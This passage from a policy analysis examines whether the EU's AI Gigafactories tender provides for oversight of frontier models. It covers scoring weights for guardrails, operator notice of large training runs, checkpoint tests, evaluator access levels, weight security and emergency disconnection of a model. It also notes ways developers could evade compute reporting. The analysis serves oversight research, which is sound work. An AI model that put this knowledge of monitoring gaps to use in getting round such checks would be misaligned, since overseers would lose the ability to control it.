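The sites also don't have to handle formally classified information. Evaluators who needed classified knowledge of weapons for a test would have to arrange a suitable facility separately.

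### Trust services

The tender comes closest to addressing AI safety in Layer 3, which covers finished AI services for public administrations and small companies. EuroHPC JU includes three kinds of "trust" services in this layer: advanced guardrails, tools for safety compliance, and auditing mechanisms that fit the AI Act.

A guardrail typically checks users' prompts and the model's answers, and blocks anything that breaks the rules. If a city council used a hosted model to answer residents' questions, a guardrail could stop the model from disclosing personal data. Auditing tools could help the council keep records and show that it had followed the law.

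These services are useful for running models, but they don't establish what a model could do without the guardrails. They are also on a different layer from most training. A team developing a frontier model would probably run its own software on Layer 1 and might never use the trust services.

A bidder could still offer tests for dangerous capabilities as a safety compliance tool. The experts assess how well the services cover a model's whole lifecycle, so they might give the bidder credit for these tests, but they could also give full marks to a bid without them.

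### How much safety counts in the score

EuroHPC JU calculates the final score of each bid from three components, each marked out of 100:

Final score = 0.5 × X1 + 0.25 × X2 + 0.25 × X3

X1 is the quality of the bid, X2 the site's scale and services, and X3 the price of public access time. Each of these except the price has several parts. Multiplying out the weights gives the most that each part can add to the final score:

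| Part of the bid | Maximum points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Price of public access time | 25 |
| Financial feasibility | 20 |
| Technical quality | 20 |
| *of which quality of service, including security and trustworthiness* | *3* |
| *of which speed tests* | *3* |
| *of which sustainability* | *2* |
| Number of chips | 12.5 |
| Impact on Europe, including technological sovereignty | 10 |
| Layers 1 and 2: infrastructure and development tools | 6.25 |
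| Layer 3: finished AI services, including trust services | 6.25 |

X2 makes up a quarter of the final score, and Layer 3 carries 25 of X2's 100 points, so Layer 3 can add at most 6.25 points to the final score. Trust services have no separate weight and share those points with hosted models, specialised tools and support for AI agents. If the experts gave trust services half of Layer 3's weight, those services would be worth about 3 points.

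Security and trustworthiness is part of a criterion worth 15 of 100 technical points. The technical score makes up 40% of X1, and X1 makes up half of the final score, so the criterion adds at most 15 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 3 points to the final score. The criterion also covers customer support, user screening and whether qualified staff run the site from within the EU. Under "trustworthiness", bidders describe how they manage information security, encrypt data and plan to replace encryption that quantum computers could break.

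A bid needs at least 9 of the 15 points to stay in the competition, so the real difference between a bare pass and full marks is only 1.2 points in the final score. A bid with a price 5% above the cheapest loses about as much:

25 × (1 − 1/1.05) ≈ 1.2.

A consortium that had to raise its prices by more than 5% to pay for excellent security could therefore score lower than it would with adequate security. It might still choose the better security to attract customers.

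Layer 3 has no minimum mark of its own, but a bid without a clear path to providing these services would lose many points. Full marks for Layer 3 would offset a price one-third above the cheapest. If trust services alone were worth 3 points, full marks for them would offset a price about 14% above the cheapest. Bidders therefore have some reason to offer decent guardrails, but much more reason to offer cheap computing.

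EuroHPC is also more precise about energy than about safety. A site that uses at most 10% more electricity than its computing equipment needs gets an "excellent" for energy efficiency, and EuroHPC grades water and renewable power similarly. The experts have to judge what is good enough for guardrails and auditing tools.

### Who assesses the bids

Five to seven technical experts will assess the bids' technical quality and likely impact, and check the figures on scale and price. Three to six financial experts will examine the business plans. EuroHPC JU chooses the technical experts for knowledge "relevant to the scope of the call" and doesn't require any of them to specialise in AI safety or model evaluation.

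It could still appoint a specialist, who would help judge the trust services and the isolated zones. But the specialist could hardly reject a bid for lacking something the tender doesn't ask for.

The experts only advise. EuroHPC's executive director draws up the final ranking and can suggest changes to the experts' order, and the Governing Board makes the decision. The Commission and the participating states sit on that board, along with three private members.

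### Testing at the AI Factories

Some of the smaller AI Factories help companies understand the AI Act or develop trustworthy applications, but none seems to offer its users tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. EuroHPC plans to link the centres more closely, mainly through common services, shared rules and better access to data.

The EU funds separate Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where companies can try out AI products in areas such as health care, farming and manufacturing. A company might use one to test whether a robot works safely in a factory. Testing whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a biological weapon takes different specialists and much stricter security.

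EuroHPC rewards gigafactory bidders for plans to connect with the AI Factories. If the Factories developed good safety tests, the gigafactories could adopt them, but the Factories currently have few such tests.

### Whether a tender should regulate models

The lack of testing requirements has a reasonable explanation. EuroHPC is buying computing time, and EU procurement law generally requires the criteria for choosing a winner to relate to what the authority is buying. The AI Act already covers models wherever developers train them, whereas rules in the tender would bind only gigafactory customers. An operator that is good at cooling and networks may also be a poor judge of biological risks.

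This is a good argument against making operators decide which models are safe, but a less convincing one for leaving evaluation out entirely, because EuroHPC already uses the tender for much more than buying computing time. Bidders have to plan for European software within four years of opening, and gain points for reusing waste heat and developing Europe's AI workforce. EuroHPC also set conditions on ownership and foreign access, as the European AI Forum had urged in March. It could have set conditions on evaluators' access too, without asking operators to judge any model.

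The omissions also differ in how easily the EU can fix them. It can give evaluators some of its own public access time without changing the tender. But to have an operator report large training runs or let evaluators into a private customer's part of the site, the EU will need the operator's agreement or a legal power that clearly covers the operator.

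## What oversight would have to be ready, and by when

Suppose the first large gigafactory opens on 1 July 2028 with 40,000 H100-equivalents and rents them all to one developer. At 40% utilisation, the training compute for the developer's model passes 10^25 FLOP on 8 July and reaches 10^26 in mid-September. Nobody can hire a team of evaluators or build a secure test area in a week, so most of the preparation has to happen before the site opens.

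Some oversight would have to be ready before the first full-size gigafactory. The EUROPA consortium is probably already using EuroHPC's supercomputers and could finish its model in the second half of 2027. Full-size gigafactories are unlikely before 2029, but they would leave evaluators much less time during each training run.

| Ready by | What someone could train | What has to exist | Time to set up |
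|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | A large open model on EuroHPC's supercomputers, possibly above 10^25 FLOP | Contact between EuroHPC and the AI Office, tests of the finished model, an agreement on its release | 1–3 months |
| Contract signature, from early 2027 | Nothing new | Terms for notice, evaluators' access and emergencies at each site | 3–6 months |
| Mid-2028 to the end of 2028 | 10^25 FLOP in 7–12 days, or 10^26 in 73–117 days, at a Phase 1 site | Notice of large runs, checkpoint tests, an isolated test area, reserved computing time, an emergency contact at all hours | 6–18 months |
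| 2029 or later | 10^26 FLOP in 29–39 days at a full-size site | All of the above at greater speed, and one site that can resist foreign intelligence services | 2 years or more for the secure site |

The set-up times are rough estimates, but recent cases give some idea. The AI Office took more than five months after bidding closed to announce a winner for its contract for biological and chemical tests. The amendment that let EuroHPC support gigafactories took six months, from July 2025 to January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was quick for an EU law, partly because the Council could adopt it after only consulting Parliament. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which needed both institutions to agree, took about eight months.

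Physical security is the most urgent item for the gigafactories. Euronews reported that construction should begin at the start of 2027. Even if it starts a few months late, the consortia will soon be deciding where the walls, cables and entrances go.

### Notice from the site operator

The AI Office will normally learn of a large training run from the developer, so it needs another source if the developer says nothing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime based on compute thresholds has an independent technical way to check that developers report their compute accurately or disclose every run they should.

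The operator is well placed to help, because it bills its customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for companies that rent out computing power: securing it, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off those who break the rules. It concludes that an operator can probably tell from information it mostly already has whether a job is training or running a model, and how much compute it has used. The operator would need to see a customer's code and data to tell what data the customer is using or whether the customer has run a particular safety test.

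An operator counts chip-hours rather than FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. A developer who trains with 8-bit numbers might need only half as many, so 3.5 million hours would be a sensible threshold for notifying the AI Office. A customer using a whole Phase 1 site would reach that threshold in less than four days, and one using a whole full-size large site would reach it in a day and a half. The operator should therefore notify the Office when a customer books that many hours, and also if a smaller job grows past the threshold.

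The notice could be short, listing the customer's name, the number of chips, the dates, and whether the customer plans to train a model. Two extra staff at each of seven sites would cost about €2 million a year, at the €150,000 per specialist used earlier.

Customers will object that a planned training run is a trade secret, particularly if a competitor owns part of the site. The operator could partly address this by sending the notice only to the AI Office and keeping it from the consortium's other members. Operators may have to check on their customers anyway. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a preliminary and non-binding presentation, states that operators with American chips will have to ensure compliance with US restrictions on how the chips are used. If operators can do that, they can presumably also send the AI Office a one-page form.

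A determined developer could still split a training run between several accounts or sites, or rent through a cloud company that doesn't pass on its customers' names. The operator or an anchor customer might also train its own model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), an early proposal for identity checks by computing companies, suggested that large companies might have to keep similar records of their internal use.

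The records the law already requires would come too late. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), each gigafactory must send EuroHPC's Governing Board an audit report by 31 January on the use of the EU's computing time in the previous financial year. If a project trained a model in February 2029, the report covering it might not arrive until January 2030. These reports needn't cover training runs that private customers paid for.

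Notice of large training runs also does not cover what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats compute thresholds as useful for identifying models that may be very capable, but not as a system for governing them once training ends.

### Tests during training

During a long training run, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so they can resume after a fault. Evaluators can test these checkpoints for emerging dangerous abilities while there is still time to improve security or change the release plan.

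Test dates need to be set in advance, or the developer can always put off the tests until the training run is nearly over. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates whether developers commit to testing after a set increase in compute or period of time. It gave one framework 0% on this point because the developer promised only to "typically repeat evaluations" as a model neared or completed training.

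One simple schedule would be to test the model at 10^25 FLOP and each time its total training compute doubles after that. For a hypothetical 3 × 10^26 FLOP model that a consortium trains in 88 days at a full-size site, the tests would fall on about days 3, 6, 12, 23 and 47, with a full evaluation at the end. The first few tests would have to be automated because they are so close together. Specialists could then spend a week or two on each of the copies saved on days 23 and 47.

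The developer can run most of these tests, as it would under the Code of Practice, and the AI Office or one of its contractors can repeat a few. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* similarly expects independent bodies to take over some of the companies' testing over time, and suggests testing models during training to catch threats earlier.

Testing needn't stop the training run, because evaluators can test a copy of the model on other chips. Leaving 100,000 H100-equivalents idle would cost €6 million a day at the tender's sample price of €2.50 per chip-hour. Pausing makes sense only if a test result crosses a limit that the developer and the AI Office agreed on beforehand.

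A reassuring test result halfway through training is weak evidence about the finished model, because an unfinished model often follows instructions badly and the developer will later teach it to use tools and work through long tasks. Checkpoint tests are therefore more useful for early warning than for clearing a model for release.

### Access for outside evaluators

The Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels:

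| Level | What evaluators can do | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask the model questions and read its answers, with minimal background information | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Also see some of the model's internal workings, with substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Examine all of the model's internal workings and retrain it, with comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

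Evaluators also need time. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators' access before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but hardly enough to design new ones or explain a surprising result.

A developer that plans to publish its weights should give evaluators the highest level of access. After publication, anyone with enough chips can inspect and retrain the model, so tests that only prompt it would miss much of what an attacker could do. The usual objection, that evaluators might leak the weights, is also weaker if the developer is about to publish them. The developer may still want to protect its training data and methods.

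For other models, Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards that auditors use in other industries, such as temporary accounts, staff screening, on-site reading rooms and records of everything an evaluator opens. Software can also let evaluators study a model's internal workings without being able to copy it. These arrangements take up the developer's staff time, which could burden a small European consortium. Appointing one person to deal with the evaluators would help.

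An isolated area in the gigafactory would be the obvious place for the tests. The operator would supply the room and machines, and the AI Office or its contractors would supply the staff. The 120 person-weeks estimated earlier for one full evaluation would cost roughly €400,000.

### Computing power for an evaluation

Nobody has established how much computing power an evaluation should get. Reserving 1% of what the developer used for training gives a generous but manageable figure. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the evaluation needs

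10^24 / (3.4 × 10^19) ≈ 29,000 chip-days,

or about 1,000 H100-equivalents for 29 days. This comes to 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost about €1.8 million at €2.50 each.

The simpler set of tests described earlier takes 10^22 FLOP. The other 99% of the compute would let evaluators retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, test several checkpoints, and have AI agents attempt long tasks hundreds of times.

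Much of this work involves running the model rather than training it. If utilisation were only 10% throughout, the same 10^24 FLOP would take 2.8 million chip-hours and cost €7 million. The next table compares both cases with the estimated public access time in Phase 1.

| Public access time | Chip-hours a year | Share for one evaluation at 40% utilisation | Share at 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
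| One medium site | 13 million | 5% | 21% |
| One large site | 28 million | 2.5% | 10% |
| All seven sites | 136 million | 0.5% | 2% |

One evaluation a year would therefore take a modest share of the public time at a large site. While it ran, though, it would use 1,000 chips, nearly a third of the 3,150 that the public buyers could run continuously. If the EU provided all the time from its own half, all the percentages would double.

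Other users would lose that time. The Council of the European Union gave public bodies and small companies' innovation projects free access to the EU's share, and guaranteed reserved capacity for EU-funded research. With 10^24 FLOP, a research group could train a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of OpenEuroLLM's larger one, on about 5 trillion tokens. The EU could reduce this loss by releasing evaluators' reserved hours to other users whenever the evaluators didn't need them.

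Evaluation is also easier to split across sites than training, because most tests can run independently. Evaluators could use about 140 chips at each of the seven sites. This would be fine for a model with public weights, but copying secret weights to all seven sites would create more places to steal them from.

EuroHPC could reserve computing time for testing powerful models without a new law. The regulation lets EuroHPC's Governing Board set special rules for allocating the EU's computing time to strategic or security-related projects, and such testing could count as either. EuroHPC JU said in its June presentation that the public buyers may also pass their hours on to others.

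Users of the EU's hours must live, be established or be located in a member state or in a country associated with one of three EU funding programmes. The UK takes part in Horizon Europe, so its AI Security Institute should qualify. METR, which is based in California, might have to send staff to Europe or work through a European partner.

### Protection of the weights

If someone steals a model before the tests are finished, the EU and the developer lose control over its release. RAND's scale describes how capable an attacker a developer can keep out:

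| Security level | Attackers that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups, and insiders such as dishonest employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable intelligence services |
| 5 | Those services' highest-priority operations |

Level 3 is a reasonable target for every gigafactory that hosts a secret systemic-risk model. It requires measures such as limiting how many people can access the complete weights, having two people approve any copy, and restricting how much data can leave the building. The operator can design these into the site, while the developer has to control its own staff and software.

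At Level 4, the attacker may have years to prepare, access to unknown software flaws and agents inside a supplier. The consortium would need separate buildings or halls, tight control over hardware and a specialist security team, probably with help from national intelligence services. There seems to be no public estimate of what this would cost for a gigafactory. If it added only 5% to the cost of a €4–5 billion site, that would be €200–250 million, at least as much as the EU's entire Phase 1 payment to a large gigafactory.

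A consortium could save money by securing only part of a site. A secure area with 1,000 H100-equivalents would be large enough for evaluators, but a developer would need more than three months to train a model there with even a third of 10^25 FLOP. Protecting a frontier training run therefore requires securing most of the site's chips.

Spending this much would be especially hard to justify for a model that its developer will publish a month later. At most sites, upgrading from Level 2 to Level 3 would probably do more good.

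### Who may delay a release

The developer of an open model can publish the weights before officials have found grounds to use their powers. Someone therefore needs the right to delay the release until the tests are finished.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise the release of potentially high-risk models. If the results weren't good enough, they could ask for more tests, better safeguards or further training.

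A licence of this kind might make officials too cautious, because they would be blamed if a model they approved caused harm, but rarely if they delayed a harmless one. A short waiting period would avoid part of this problem. The developer would give the AI Office the final model and its test results 20 business days before publishing the weights. The developer could go ahead after that time unless the Office had raised a serious concern, in which case the Office could extend the period once and would have to give reasons.

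The developer would lose little computing power during the wait, since it could use its chips or give them up in the meantime. It might lose some customers or publicity to a competitor. Developers that offer a model only on their own servers could have a shorter wait or none, because they can still withdraw it.

The law currently favours releasing models trained with the EU's own computing time. The Council of the European Union's regulation allows EuroHPC to give free computing time to competitively selected projects that develop open frontier models. These models "shall be made widely available" to public authorities, scientists and businesses in Europe, and the regulation makes no exception for a model that fails a safety test.

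EuroHPC could deal with this by changing the competition rules so that the duty to share a model begins only after the evaluation. If the results were worrying, the developer could offer access through a protected server instead of publishing the weights. It is unclear whether that would still count as an open model, so it would be better to settle the question before choosing a winner. For EUROPA, which has already won, the Commission would probably need the consortium's agreement.

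The AI Office should make the decision to delay and publish its reasons, rather than leave that decision to EuroHPC, whose job is to make the sites succeed.

### Incident response

A gigafactory would need someone on duty at all times who knows when to cut a model's network connection and has permission to do so without first consulting the customer's lawyers. Otherwise, it could repeat the OpenAI incident, in which staff saw a warning and let the evaluation continue.

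The operator can do this without understanding the model. It controls the cables and can see unusual amounts of outgoing traffic even if it can't read the contents. In Heim and colleagues' terms, it would be acting as an enforcer, the most intrusive of their four roles.

Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes five or six people, or up to €900,000 a year at €150,000 each. Gigafactories will already have technical staff on site at all hours, so their extra costs would mostly be for training and exercises. Staffing a post would be harder for the AI Office, where six people are about a seventh of the safety unit. The Office could share the duty with the EU's cybersecurity agency and national response teams, as long as whoever answers the phone can reach AI specialists.

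A false alarm could interrupt a very expensive training run. Cutting the internet connection is much less disruptive than switching off the chips, because many runs can continue offline if their data is already on site. The contract could let the operator disconnect a model immediately but require a second person, preferably from the developer, to approve a full shutdown, unless the model was still causing harm after being disconnected.

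The two sides should practise this before the first customer arrives. EuroHPC JU has to accept a technical audit before a site reaches operational readiness, and that audit would be a natural time for an exercise. The tender doesn't require an exercise, so the consortium would have to agree to it.

### Which measures need new law

How much the EU can do under existing law depends mainly on who pays for the computing time:

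| Measure | Developer uses the EU's computing time | Private customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large runs | EuroHPC can require it | Needs the operator's agreement or new law |
| Tests at set points in training | EuroHPC can require them | Voluntary under the Code; a binding schedule needs new law |
| Access for evaluators | EuroHPC can require it | The Commission can demand it from the provider; a direct duty on the operator needs a contract or new law |
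| A set security level | EuroHPC can require it if the site offers it | The Act requires adequate protection; a specific RAND level needs agreement or new law |
| A waiting period before release | EuroHPC can require it | Needs new law |
| Power for the operator to disconnect a model | Needs a clause in the operator's contract | Needs a clause in the customer's contract, or new law |

EuroHPC can set these requirements for the EU's half of the public time because its Governing Board decides the conditions of access. The member states would have to adopt the same requirements for the time they buy, or a developer could avoid EuroHPC's requirements by applying to a member state instead.

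Requirements for public users would probably miss the largest models, which are more likely to come from private customers. A new law that applied only to gigafactories could drive those customers to private data centres. An amendment to the AI Act could cover every large data centre in the EU, but it would be more controversial and take longer.

### The remaining moments of leverage

Bidders for the medium sites have until 4 February 2027 to improve their offers. EuroHPC can't add major requirements now, but a consortium could volunteer an isolated test area or promise to report large training runs. That might gain it a point or so for security, and it would have a better answer when governments ask how it will supervise its customers.

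EuroHPC has limited room to change the contracts when it signs them in 2027, because bidders accept the model contract by submitting a tender and EuroHPC can't rewrite the important terms for the winner alone. However, the Council of the European Union requires each hosting agreement, in this case the framework contract, to provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" of the site to protect the EU's security and strategic interests. EuroHPC could argue that this scrutiny includes brief notification of very large runs. If the consortium disagreed, a voluntary side agreement would be safer than a legal dispute.

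That agreement should also set the working rules of the Public Governance Body. According to the June presentation, the Commission and each national authority that buys computing time will have one representative each, so the AI Office would be represented only if one of its officials took the Commission's seat. The rules could entitle the body to regular figures on the site's largest customers. If a consortium wanted to hand a site meant for many European users to a single AI developer for several years, the body could reasonably call that a change of strategic purpose and claim a say in the decision.

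When EuroHPC buys more computing time, it could also buy secure test facilities and technical support for evaluators without reopening the original competition. It can sign new Specific Contracts throughout the 78 months of the framework contract, and each can include a different mix of services. EuroHPC JU indicated that these contracts can run for up to 24 months after the framework contract expires, so for a site that signs in January 2027, the last ones could run until mid-2035.

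The EU has the most leverage before Phase 2. Lawmakers can attach conditions to the expansion money while they negotiate the 2028–2034 budget and its funding programmes, but EuroHPC can't simply impose a new obligation in 2028 and withhold the money. The threat of losing that money would matter little to a consortium with enough private customers to expand without it.

Phase 2 also depends on the EU setting up a successor to EuroHPC, which will probably require a new founding regulation. Lawmakers could use that regulation, rather than a separate law, to require notice of large training runs and access for evaluators at every gigafactory. If the regulation takes eight months to pass and gives operators six months to prepare, the Commission would have to propose it by about May 2027 for those duties to apply when the first site opens in July 2028.
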